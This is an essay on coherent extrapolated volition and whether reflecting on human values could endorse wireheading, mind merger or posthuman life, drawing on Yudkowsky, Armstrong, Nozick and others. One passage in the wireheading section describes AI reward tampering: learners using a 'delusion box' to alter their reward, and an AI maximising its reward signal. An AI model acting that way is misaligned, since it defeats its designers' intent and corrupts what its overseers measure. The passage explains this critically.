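# Wireheading, Merged Minds and Posthuman Life as Results of Extrapolating Human Values

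## What it means to extrapolate values, and the three outcomes in question

Value extrapolation is a procedure that takes people's present values and works out what they would value if they knew more and reflected better. Philosophers developed versions of the idea in the twentieth century to explain what makes something good or right. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because he thought no programmer was wise enough to write down humanity's values directly. The idea is appealing because people make mistakes and would mostly like to correct them. But the corrected values might recommend things that horrify most people now, including producing pleasure by acting directly on brains, merging many minds into one, and giving up biological human life.

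In a 2013 post titled *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined his own values leading to an appalling result. He begins by wanting to be more altruistic. The more altruistic version goes further and makes himself a perfect utilitarian towards humans who also cares more about animals. His successor sees no good reason to rank humans above animals and cares equally about all sentient creatures. Sentience has no clear boundary, so the next version cares about all living things. Viruses blur the boundary of life, so the one after that cares about everything worthwhile, including art. The sixth Armstrong values everything, because beauty may be anywhere. The seventh notices that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, and concludes that he should destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

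Armstrong claimed only that this could happen, not that it would. He did not think the last version's values were justified by having developed from his own, since torture could also make him accept almost any values. He wrote that now that he knew where the path led, he would have to change it. Some of his readers disagreed. One thought the steps were ridiculous, but held that the first Armstrong should have no say on the conclusion until he has gone through all the arguments. This reader compared him to an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because rights for women would come next. Another reader imagined a conversation in which an AI asks which step to forbid, and by what general rule. The human cannot say and asks the AI to make him a little smarter, and the AI then asks which upgrades are safe.

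Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives an opposing case. Suppose the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, extrapolated their own values and looked at the result before acting on it. They would have been horrified to see a future without glorious deaths in combat. Most modern readers side with the extrapolation here, though they side with Armstrong against his seventh self. Yet Armstrong and the Greeks are in much the same position. Both face a conclusion that offends their convictions, and neither has yet gone through the reasoning that leads to it. In each case, either the procedure has failed or their present judgment is wrong, and the strength of their horror does not settle which.

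### From Fred's diamond to humanity's wishes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would honour his decision without helping him. In a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his "volition". We can find it by imagining a Fred who knows where the diamond is. An idealisation is the set of changes that turns an actual person into the hypothetical one whose values count. In this example, the only change is that Fred learns where the diamond is.

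Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we ask him how to write a safe AI. To answer, he would need years of education, and he would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask and perhaps become more intelligent. He could change in different ways that would lead to different answers, and today's Fred would probably not recognise any of them. But he already has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip.

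Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone alive. The first four clauses of Yudkowsky's definition describe the idealisation. CEV is what we would wish if we "knew more", as with the boxes, and "thought faster", which he extends to thinking better. We would also be "more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, so the extrapolation leaves the murder out. We would also have "grown up farther together", because people form their values in company, and extrapolating a person alone would be a poor guide to anyone's values.

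The remaining clauses describe how the system should act on the extrapolated wishes. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, it should keep options open. Where wishes conflict, it should weigh them by strength and clarity as well as number, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. A desire enters the calculation only if its owner would want it included, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's summary of CEV, Yudkowsky explains that the AI should act only on the parts of the result that cohere, so the word "coherent" does not imply that all wishes will agree.

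He also names three measures of how far one can rely on an extrapolated wish. He calls them ad hoc, but they are useful throughout the subject.

- Spread is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nothing knowable today would improve the estimate, his volition has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain if he did not.
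- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the wish to the person as he is now. At short distance Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance he would find the wish blankly incomprehensible.

The three outcomes that horrify people today lie at least a medium distance away in extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks humans can safely extrapolate one another only over short distances, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering for others' good. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's answer should stand. He allows a superintelligence to extrapolate further, but with a bias towards caution. If our distant descendants would very probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp, that may be a good reason to stop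 anyone destroying existing cheesecake but a poor reason to fill our lives with it now. Under this rule, distant wishes could be used to block a future much more easily than to impose one. However, Yudkowsky weakened this protection in a late revision by moving the rule out of the starting design, because he thought a sufficiently strong agreement should be able to rewrite the design without a compromise at every step.

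In Yudkowsky's account, the purpose of CEV is "to ask what solution we want", not to serve as a blueprint for the future. Humanity's extrapolated wishes would determine the next arrangement, which might be another superintelligence, a constitution, or no AI at all. A merger of minds, for example, could therefore be the policy of CEV's replacement, or of an arrangement several replacements later, rather than something CEV itself brings about. According to Arbital, CEV is also far too difficult a target for anyone's first advanced AI.

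### The philosophers' ideal advisers

Moral philosophers had been appealing to the judgments of imaginary people for some time. Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. According to EPFL's list, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything vividly, has no personal stake or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Limiting the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts keeps the definition from being circular, since an observer who already knew what was right could not help to define it.

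Later writers replaced the impartial observer with an improved version of the person concerned. According to Kurt Norlin (1995), their common thesis is roughly that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in intellect and imagination, her situation and the different ways her life could go. Richard Brandt counts only the desires that survive full and vivid exposure to the relevant information. Peter Railton asks instead what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. David Lewis identifies values with what we would be disposed to desire to desire, given the fullest imaginative acquaintance with them. Michael Smith ties a person's reasons to what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, and expects fully rational people to agree. In John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which involves no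 idealized adviser, a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases against each other until they fit.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a dilemma, due to Don Loeb, that arises in choosing between Brandt's account and Railton's and concerns how far an idealized self may be from the actual person. Brandt's account bases a person's good on how she herself would respond to more information. But it can use only as much information as she could take in, and facts beyond her grasp may also matter to her good. Railton's account can use all the facts, but it then relies on the desires of "Super Me", who may have little in common with the person he advises. CEV is close to Railton's account, since it allows for greater intelligence as well as more knowledge. Fred would plainly still be Fred if he learned one more fact, but a mind that had absorbed every relevant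 fact and argument might be a stranger to him, and one would expect recommendations of bliss or merger to come from such a mind.

### Two senses of "correct"

An extrapolation can be correct in two senses. It can be faithful to the chosen procedure, meaning that the people concerned really would hold these values under the stated conditions, or its result can be right by a standard independent of the procedure. Much of the disagreement over Armstrong's example comes from confusing the two. One reader pointed out that the fifth Armstrong's decision to "value all worthwhile things" is circular. That reader was denying that the extrapolation is faithful, since a cleverer Armstrong would have noticed the circularity. Armstrong was prepared to grant that it was faithful, but he still rejected the result.

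How far the two senses can differ depends on what moral judgments are about. According to moral realism, some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, or would think after any amount of reflection. An extrapolation is then something like a measuring instrument, and even an excellent one may give a false reading, as when greater intelligence carries an initial prejudice to its logical conclusion. The horror people now feel at an outcome may also be mistaken, and nobody has checked how accurate either measure is.

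Subjectivists deny that there is anything further to measure. In the version that relies on idealisation, what is valuable for a person is what she would value after the right idealisation, so a faithful result of the right procedure cannot be mistaken. The difficulty is then to say which procedure is right. Extra information corrects errors like Fred's, but it does not settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake, or decide whether calm reflection should count for more than strong feeling. If a month of uninterrupted bliss would lead almost anyone to prize bliss above everything else, we still need to decide whether they learned something from the month or were corrupted by it. A subjectivist can let the person's actual attitudes determine the procedure, but then her mistakes about procedures go uncorrected. Her idealised attitudes can determine it only if somebody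 has already chosen an idealisation.

Arbital, setting out Yudkowsky's position, identifies "right", as a given person uses the word at a given time, with the extrapolated volition of that person's own brain. Yet Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. The two statements are compatible because CEV combines the wishes of all humanity, and any one person's extrapolated wishes may differ from the combined result. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people would, even after any reasonable extrapolation, endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. The other 10% would be horrified, but they would be outvoted even though they had made no mistake by their own standards and the procedure had worked.

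### Wireheading, identity dissolution and posthuman conversion

Wireheading, as applied to humans, means producing pleasure or satisfaction by acting directly on the brain instead of through events in the world. A mild form would be an implant or drug that keeps someone cheerful while she continues her work and friendships. *Wireheading Done Right* argues for a careful version designed to avoid the known pitfalls of current methods. In a stronger form, the pleasure replaces the activities. The most extreme form is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources, which need not include anything we would recognise as a person or a life.

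AI researchers also use "wireheading" to describe an AI that manipulates its reward signal instead of doing what its designers intended. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) connects this use to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their own brains. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box" that lets a reinforcement learner, a program that learns to maximise a reward signal, alter the reward it observes. They showed that such programs will use the box. Yudkowsky warned of a similar failure, in which an AI built around a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. Such an AI would have defeated its designers' purpose, whereas one that made hedonium because humanity's extrapolated values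 called for it would be working as intended. The pleasure would also be real if the designers had understood consciousness correctly.

In the technical discussion of wireheading, Hibbard argues that an agent can avoid it if its goals refer to its model of the world rather than to an incoming signal. He uses himself as an example. He does not take methamphetamine because he cares about his health and his wife, and he foresees that the drug would make him stop caring. Reducing Suffering's *How likely is wireheading* makes the same point more tentatively about intelligent agents in general. People who judge a change by their current values will choose wireheading only if they already value pleasure very highly. If extrapolating their values leads to wireheading, then either they already valued pleasure that highly or the extrapolation changed their values.

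Identity dissolution is the end of separate persons, whether through the merging of minds or through the loss of the sense and structure of a self. Mild cases would include two people whose linked brains let them share some sensations but who remain two people, and someone who has lost much of her ordinary sense of self but keeps her own memories and plans. In the extreme case, billions of minds have become one, and no part of it could separate again as one of the originals. CEV itself leaves people distinct, since it only combines their wishes into one decision, as an election does.

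Posthuman conversion replaces human biological existence with some other form. The mildest version is probably a person who chooses to have her mind uploaded to a computer and keeps her memories and character. At the other extreme are minds redesigned so thoroughly that their only link to any former human is historical. Consent is a separate question from the size of the change. Yudkowsky warned that something about even a good future is certain to horrify us, and one of his examples was a society that uploads everyone "whether they like it or not". That would alarm many people who might volunteer to be uploaded.

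The three outcomes can occur separately or together. An uploaded novelist who keeps writing novels has undergone posthuman conversion but neither of the other outcomes. A universe of hedonium would combine wireheading with the end of both persons and biology. None of the three involves suffering by definition, so whether any of them could be an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, is a separate question.

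The standard test of attitudes to wireheading is Robert Nozick's thought experiment "The Experience Machine", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asks the reader to imagine a machine that can supply any experience. A person floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain, convinced that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences. Others can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside for her sake. Nozick thinks that we would refuse to plug in for life, and that we have three reasons to refuse. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone long in the tank is neither brave nor kind nor witty, so plugging in is "a kind of suicide". And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He then adds a "transformation machine"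 that would turn us into whatever sort of person we would like to be, which is close to one of the clauses of CEV. He says that surely nobody would use it and then climb into the tank, but he offers no argument for this prediction about idealised people. In 1989 he went further and wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. If he is right, people who stopped wanting that connection after reflection would have lost something of value, even if the extrapolation was faithful.

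## How reflection can lead from ordinary values to extreme conclusions

If Nozick is right, people who are neither stupid nor wicked could reflect carefully and still lose a value that nearly everyone holds today. They might organise their values under a few principles and drop whatever did not fit. They might pursue one measure of a good life so far that it no longer matched the others, or make many small changes that added up to a large one. The result might also depend on the order in which they learned things, or on how they reflected.

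### Replacing many values with a few

People who think hard about ethics usually look for principles, because their separate judgments conflict. Suppose a man believes that it would be wrong to let a child drown to save his expensive suit. He also believes that he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ in any way that matters. These beliefs cannot all be true, so he has to choose one to give up. He might decide that distance matters after all, and go on living much as before. Or he might decide that buying the suit is wrong, and then the same reasoning applies to each later purchase, until he has given away almost everything he does not need. If he likes simple principles, he will probably decide against buying the suit, since a rule about distance looks like an exception he has made for his own convenience.

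Scientists have a reason to prefer simple theories if the truth about nature is often simple. A moral realist might claim the same about ethics, but a subjectivist cannot, because she thinks there is no independent moral truth for a simple theory to match. If she still likes simplicity, it is one of her values, and it is unclear why it should override the others.

Yudkowsky offers a way to picture what such a person could lose. He writes her values as a sum,

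U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

where x is an outcome and each term stands for one of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. He grants that human minds do not really run on utility functions. His target is the AI designer who writes down ten commandments. Even if the designer managed to copy the first ten terms, the AI would ignore the other 235, and might for example keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky meant CEV to avoid this by starting from whole human minds. But people can shorten the list for themselves. If they reflected for long enough and concluded that ten principles covered everything they cared about, a faithful extrapolation would return the ten principles. This takes Yudkowsky's argument further than he took it, and he thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory to find.

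An invented example shows how much can be lost by omitting values. Suppose someone has 245 units of resources and 245 equally important values, and each value's score is the square root of the resources she devotes to it, so quadrupling the resources only doubles the score. If she divides her resources evenly, each value scores 1 and the total is 245. If she recognises only ten values, she will devote 24.5 units to each, and each will score about 4.95, for a total of 49.5. Judged by those ten values, which together scored 10 before, her new world is about five times as good as the old one, but judged by all 245 it is only about a fifth as good. She would have no way to notice the loss, because she no longer counts the other 235 values.

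Whether she has lost anything depends on whether she valued the other 235 things for their own sake. Someone who discovers that their passion for a cause was really a wish to impress a friend may be glad to drop it. Hedonists similarly claim that people value everything else only for the sake of pleasure. If they are right, a list containing only pleasure is complete.

### Measures that agree until someone maximises them

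In ordinary life, the things on a short list of values often go together with the things left off it. People with friends, good health and interesting work, for example, also tend to be happy. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, explains why the omissions can still do harm in extreme cases. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but in the data he presents, the person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip. When two correlated measures are plotted on a graph, the points form roughly an ellipse, and the point furthest to the right is not the highest. If two bell-shaped measures have a correlation of 0.8, people who are four standard deviations above average on one will typically be only 3.2 above average on the other.

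Alexander finds the same pattern in research on national happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Latin American countries come first for positive emotion and African countries for a sense of meaning, while Australia does well on avoiding depression. He still thinks the idea of happiness has content, since anyone can see that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. He thinks children learn the word from clear cases like these, which leave open whether it refers to satisfaction with life or to pleasant feelings. Two people can therefore agree about almost every comparison and not discover that they mean slightly different things until someone asks them whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

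He thinks people learn morality in the same way, and that the results diverge much further. Under nearly every moral theory, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But taken to the extreme, utilitarianism implies filling the universe with "rats on heroin", and religious morality implies spending all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. At these extremes, the theories' judgments no longer correlate at all. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, but a believer would regard a universe of euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination rather than as second best.

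Alexander therefore replaces the ellipse with a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it does not matter which line a passenger takes. Further on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Technology largely determines how far people can travel along these lines. Today, anyone who wants lasting happiness has to get most of it through friends, work and health, because little else works for long. A superintelligence that could rebuild brains could supply the happiness without the friends, work or health.

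The same split can occur within one person. If Alexander's morality tells him to follow the Red Line and the Green Line at once, he will be horrified at whichever terminus he reaches. He suspects that this problem may be impossible to solve, since any moral rule "followed to infinity" will depart from much of what we mean by morality. He adds that it arises only for subjectivists like himself, because a realist can do what is actually right. But a realist whose evidence about right and wrong comes from ordinary cases will not know which line to take either, because that evidence will support several theories about equally well.

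One of his readers objected that a person without a definite moral system should be indifferent to these extreme outcomes, so his disgust must come from a system he already has. Another answered that the disgust could be an instinctive reaction, which is only an input to a considered judgment and may not lead to one. A third suggested scaling the rival measures so that they roughly agree about ordinary life, then choosing the future whose lowest score on any of them is highest. This would rule out hedonium as long as at least one measure gave enough weight to people and what they do. But someone would have to decide which measures to include, and a committed hedonist would include only a measure of pleasure.

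### Many small steps

Armstrong's seven versions of himself go from wanting to be more altruistic to destroying all life, and most of the steps look small. In the comments on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky asked which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who rejects the conclusion, and readers gave very different answers.

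One chose the first step, because "more altruism" does not name a single direction of improvement, and it would be a coincidence to get the early steps right without knowing what one was doing. Another chose the last, because the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them. A third stopped at equal altruism towards all sentient creatures, which he thought impossible. A fourth objected to the step from sentient creatures to all living things. Sentience may lack a sharp boundary, but that does not mean a virus has as much of it as a dog, and a wiser Armstrong would try to work out how much each creature counts. The fourth objector found a definite mistake, which someone who likes simple principles could easily make, because the sequence consists largely of refusals to draw an arbitrary line and each refusal feels like progress.

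Lukas Gloor, the reader who thought the first Armstrong should have no say until he had heard the arguments, would still be virtually certain that something had gone wrong if CEV produced this sequence. But he would base this on the reasoning at each step, not on the conclusion, because Armstrong may have failed to notice, through ignorance or bad reasoning, that his own values already imply something even more absurd. Gloor added that he had yet to hear a theory of population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be and how well off they should be, without highly counterintuitive conclusions. As another reader pointed out, philosophers have proved that every such theory violates at least one highly intuitive condition, so rejecting every theory with a repugnant implication would leave none.

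Gloor's argument is persuasive as long as each step draws out something the first Armstrong already believed. It is less persuasive if some steps replace one value with another, because the later Armstrongs then want something different, rather than knowing better what the first one wanted. If, for example, each step kept 95% of the previous version's values and the losses compounded, about 70% of the original values would remain after seven steps and about 8% after fifty. To keep 90% of them through fifty steps, each step would have to keep about 99.8%.

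These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure a percentage of someone's values. The losses would be smaller if later steps restored what earlier ones removed, or if the same few values kept changing. Some of the discarded values might also be prejudices that the person is better off without. Still, a person who never objects to a 5% change can approve all fifty steps and lose nearly all the values she started with. This is a problem for a common defence of extrapolation, which holds that we can trust a long series of changes if each version of a person approves the next. Limiting how far the final values can be from the original ones would prevent such a loss, but it might also preserve a racist's prejudices.

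How much people change also depends on how we describe their values. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill a lot of game and become chief with a computer scientist who studies Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and wants to know whether a large random board would eventually go blank. With a different upbringing, the post argues, the hunter might have been a vegetarian mathematician, so there is nothing he "really" wants apart from his circumstances. One reader replied that both people may want the same deeper things. The mathematician presumably enjoys a puzzle or hopes to gain status by publishing, and the hunter would recognise both motives. Their values may hardly differ if we describe them as curiosity and status rather than as hunting and mathematics. Another reader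 argued that if values depend on circumstances, the extrapolation has to consider many cases, which makes it harder but not meaningless.

One of Armstrong's readers observed that children face something like his choice. They can see that adults care more about work and less about play, and they might well try to prevent this change in themselves. Most adults are glad they did not prevent it, but they are products of the change, so they are not impartial judges of it.

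### The order of reflection, and galaxy Joe

Two people who start with the same values and eventually learn the same facts could still disagree. Someone might fall in love with an admirer of the Stoics, move to her town, and adopt her philosophy and her friends. If he had met someone else first, he might have read the Stoics later and disliked them. Extrapolation could have the same problem. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that no human brain can hold all knowledge, so an AI would have to choose which facts to present and in what order. She thought that hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, for instance, might make her care more. Yudkowsky accepted that even a wish to be a better person could make an extrapolation less predictable, since the whole future of someone unsure what kind of person to become may depend on that one decision.

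The "galaxy Joe" thought experiment shows how strange the result of reflection could be. An ordinary man, Joe, wants to know what he would value if he had full information. No human brain could hold that much, so the fully informed Joe has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe describes his ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines compute something Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe could create this world or one full of happy puppies. He can see what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him very seriously that choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

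By hypothesis, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe, but this does not settle whether he should trust the procedure. A subjectivist cannot check galaxy Joe's methods against independent facts about value. She can say that some ways of changing a mind, such as brainwashing or a blow to the head, are plainly illegitimate, but she needs a way to distinguish them from learning.

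It is very hard to distinguish legitimate changes in values from brainwashing. A novel could contain no falsehoods or logical errors and still regularly turn altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist who knew it would do this to her would call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her a better way to live. One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its message. If a pattern of pixels can make people believe anything, they should not trust beliefs they acquired by looking at it. But children grow attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few of us call this brainwashing. The novel also passes the test, since its effect depends on what it says, and we would still need to decide whether it had corrupted its readers.

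A person's endorsement of a procedure after going through it doesn't show that the procedure was right, because bad procedures can easily pass this test too. Someone whom a captor has brainwashed into wanting only paperclips will be grateful for the brainwashing, because without it he would never have cared about paperclips. In the discussion of *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reader gives a milder example in which humans design a utopia for dogs. The designers abolish dominance among the dogs and teach them to enjoy more complex pleasures, although the dogs wanted to be top dog and to gorge on raw meat forever. The dogs would probably not complain afterwards, but another reader warns against treating this as if they would willingly have chosen the change.

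A person's present opinion about procedures does not help much if she is torn between several, just as holding a vote does not help a group that cannot agree on a voting system. Her opinions about procedures are also only some of her attitudes, and it is not obvious why they should overrule the others. If a man enjoys a colleague's failures and wishes he did not, most of us side with the wish, but a subjectivist needs to explain why a desire about desires takes priority.

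More checking does not clearly solve the problem either. Joe could have ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, and accept a step of their reasoning only after another ten copies had examined it for just as long. But he could also have used a hundred copies or a billion years, and any of the checkers might be wrong. A practical person can stop when the answer is good enough. Stopping is harder for someone who thinks the output of the ideal procedure makes things valuable, because she has to say which procedure is ideal.

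### What it would mean if everyone ended up in the same place

The choice of procedure may not matter, because reflection might lead to the same values in the end. Armstrong suggested looking at the attractors of an extrapolation, the end points that many different starting points lead to. He argued that if there are few attractors, the result depends more on the process than on people's initial values. A reader replied that having few attractors might instead mean that objective morality exists. Armstrong then claimed that if ten trillion starting points led to a thousand end points, moral realism would be wrong and the process would be flawed as well. Another reader did not see why, since a search for good solutions often finds far fewer solutions than it has starting points.

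Both explanations could account for people agreeing at the end. If everyone took heroin every day for a year as part of the procedure, most of them might well agree afterward that heroin was very important, but people who studied arithmetic would also agree about sums. Telling the two explanations apart would require varying the procedure as well as the people. If the same people reached one set of values by reflecting alone and another by reflecting with others, the procedure would be causing the difference. If they reached the same values through many different procedures, it would be less plausible that the procedure had produced their agreement. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that different starting designs for CEV might settle into different self-consistent definitions of volition, or might all converge. He thought that a CEV could survey these possibilities to see whether one stood out as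 best.

Even if many procedures converged on the same conclusion, that would not prove it right. Some idea might be so seductive that every version of Joe would succumb to it, whatever precautions he took, even if it were wrong. The shared features of human brains might have a similar effect, for example if nearly everyone who experienced extreme bliss came to want it above all else.

Extrapolation could still be useful if it did not converge. Joe's possible selves might disagree about machines of light but agree that he should not devote his life to eating bricks. If nearly all of them reject something, he has a good reason to avoid it, even if they cannot agree on what he should do instead. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's original rule that it should be easier to use distant wishes to prevent a future than to bring one about.

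### Whether idealised values have authority

The philosopher who devised galaxy Joe draws the stronger conclusion that idealised values have no automatic authority over anyone. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The philosopher replied that the friend could refuse to follow such a self. Even if it is a fact about the friend that he would become Voldemort under certain conditions, he still has to choose how to respond to that fact. In the philosopher's view, idealised selves are advisers we can decide to trust, and deciding to trust a very alien one is partly deciding whom to become. He would listen to a ghostly version of himself that could travel anywhere and watch how things turned out but was not much cleverer than he is. His trust fades as he imagines the ghost building civilisations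 and growing stranger.

Many people who defend idealisation hold a more modest view than the one the philosopher attacks. Someone who is cold and exhausted would do well to rest before trying to solve a hard problem, and people organise conferences because they expect to reach better conclusions that way. Similarly, it makes sense to pass a difficult question to a version of oneself with more time and better information. He agrees that this is often wise. It justifies deferring to an idealised self who is likely to do better than we would, but it does not make that self's opinions the definition of what is good.

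David Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) raises the same difficulty for the theories of value themselves, using an example about a watch that David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) quotes in reply. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check the watch's battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a fresh battery would not make it any more accurate. Similarly, Enoch argues, improving people's information and reasoning makes sense if they are trying to discover independent facts about value, but subjectivists deny that there are any. Subjectivists could rely on people's actual desires, but then they would have to accept plainly wrong answers, such as that it is good for a woman to marry a sweetheart who will make her miserable. If they improve the desires just to avoid such answers, the improvement is ad hoc.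 Enoch exempts theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value instead of describing it.

Sobel thinks that subjectivists have a good reason to idealise. If someone wants a thing only because she is wrong about what it is like, then in a sense she wants something she has imagined instead. An informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. He compares the idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, and they can do this without any idea which flavour ought to win. They only need to get right what each flavour tastes like to her, which is an ordinary fact, and her preference then decides the winner. The result would not be alien to her either, since a flavour she has never tried may suit her very well.

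This is a good answer to Enoch for short extrapolations, though he was not satisfied and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. It gives much less support to long ones. Sobel justifies giving people an accurate forecast of their options, and says an idealisation that cannot provide this loses its justification. His argument does not require people to become more consistent, give up desires they dislike, or become much more intelligent, except where this helps them understand what an option is like. He also admits that a perfect forecast of every option may be impossible. As he argued in earlier work, someone who has had many first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody would. Similarly, a person who has spent a month in perfect bliss may know exactly what bliss is like but no longer be able to appreciate her former life as she once did.

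Galaxy Joe understands the machines of light he is asking for, so by Sobel's standard they are truly what he desires. It is much less clear that this desire is also Joe's, because Joe would have to become a different kind of mind to understand the machines.

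## The argument for optimising brain states directly

Nobody with an ordinary brain can see what is good about galaxy Joe's machines of light. Pleasure is different. Everyone has felt some of it, and nearly everyone thinks that more would be better if it cost them nothing else. An argument that reflection leads to wireheading can therefore start from something people already value. In its strongest form it has four premises:

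1. Only experience matters in itself.
2. People are attached to other things, such as friendship, knowledge and contact with reality, because of the feelings those things produce.
3. People who come to understand this about an attachment will, on reflection, give it up.
4. Direct stimulation of the brain is the cheapest source of the feelings.

If all four claims are true, people who reflected well would come to see friends and knowledge as sources of feeling, and would then switch to a source that takes fewer resources. An extrapolation returns whatever people would value after reflection, whether or not they would be right. It therefore depends more on the two claims about attachments than on the claim that only experience matters, which could be true even if nobody ever believed it.

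### Whether only experience matters

Hedonist utilitarians hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Few philosophers now agree with them. Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness*, which defends hedonism against Nozick's experience machine, lists only a handful of other supporters. Ben Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* attributes the decline to three objections, including Nozick's. Bramble's own case rests on the "experience requirement", the idea that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being's life feels like from the inside. Suppose a man despises his wife but hides it so well that it never affects her experience. By this requirement, he has not harmed her. Many people think he has, and they will reject the argument at this step.

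Someone who accepts the requirement need not be a hedonist. The philosopher Richard Kraut (2024) sees no value in a virtue that is never active and involves no conscious thoughts, feelings or desires. But he thinks intellectual exploration, loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment are all experiences that make a life go well, and he does not reduce them to pleasure. Someone who agreed with him might accept a machine, but would want it to provide a whole inner life instead of one intense sensation. It is also unclear whether there is one sensation to intensify, since Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, could find no quality that his refined and coarse pleasures shared.

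Pummer (2017) defends hedonism by attacking pluralism, the view that pleasure is one of several things good in themselves. His challenge concerns "lopsided" lives, which do very well by one measure and very badly by another, such as a life of constant agony that is also full of knowledge and achievement. A pluralist who simply adds these goods together must accept that enough knowledge would make this a good life, however bad the agony. She can avoid this by limiting how much knowledge can contribute, but then she has to justify the limit. She also has to decide whether a life of endless bliss with nothing else in it is good. If enough bliss can make up for everything missing, her values may lead to wireheading too.

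### What attachments are for

The claim that people care about other things because of the feelings they produce is close to motivational hedonism, the view that people always act to get pleasure or avoid pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the obvious objection that people sometimes do things that hurt them, such as stepping under a shower that they expect to be pleasantly warm but that scalds them. Motivational hedonists reply that people pursue what they think will please them and are sometimes wrong. This answers the objection but makes the theory very hard to refute, since one can say of any action that the person expected to enjoy it.

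In 2011 a defender of wireheading collected every counterargument they could find and judged them all weak. They said that if they got something they had wanted and felt no reward, they would conclude that they had predicted badly or been cheated, not that they valued it for its own sake. Many people will recognise this reaction from cases like a promotion that brings no joy, but it fits other cases badly. Suppose a man is about to fall off a cliff and his friend wants to save him. The friend could satisfy this want by pulling the man back, or by altering his own brain so that he believes he has done so. Hardly any friend would think the two equally good.

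The cliff example separates how a desire works from what it is for. Hibbard relied on a similar distinction when he argued that artificial agents can avoid wireheading if their goals refer to their model of the world. Human desires might likewise work through feelings and still be for things outside the brain.

One respondent to the 2011 defence conceded part of it. He valued the taste of good food for itself, and accepted that an imitation of that pleasure would be just as much a pleasure. But people also enjoy being strong, knowledgeable or charming. Someone who only feels strong still cannot lift anything, so he thought the machine would be deceiving its user about pleasures like these.

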